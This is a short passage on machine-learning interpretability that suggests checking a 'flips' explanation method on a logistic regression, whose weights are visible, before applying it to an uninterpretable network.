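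An interpretable model is more useful for testing the method itself. The analyst can compute flips for a logistic regression and check that their first component matches the model's visible weights, after allowing for the units. A mismatch would reveal an error in the solver, the scaling or the decomposition before the analyst applies them to a network whose weights can't be interpreted directly.
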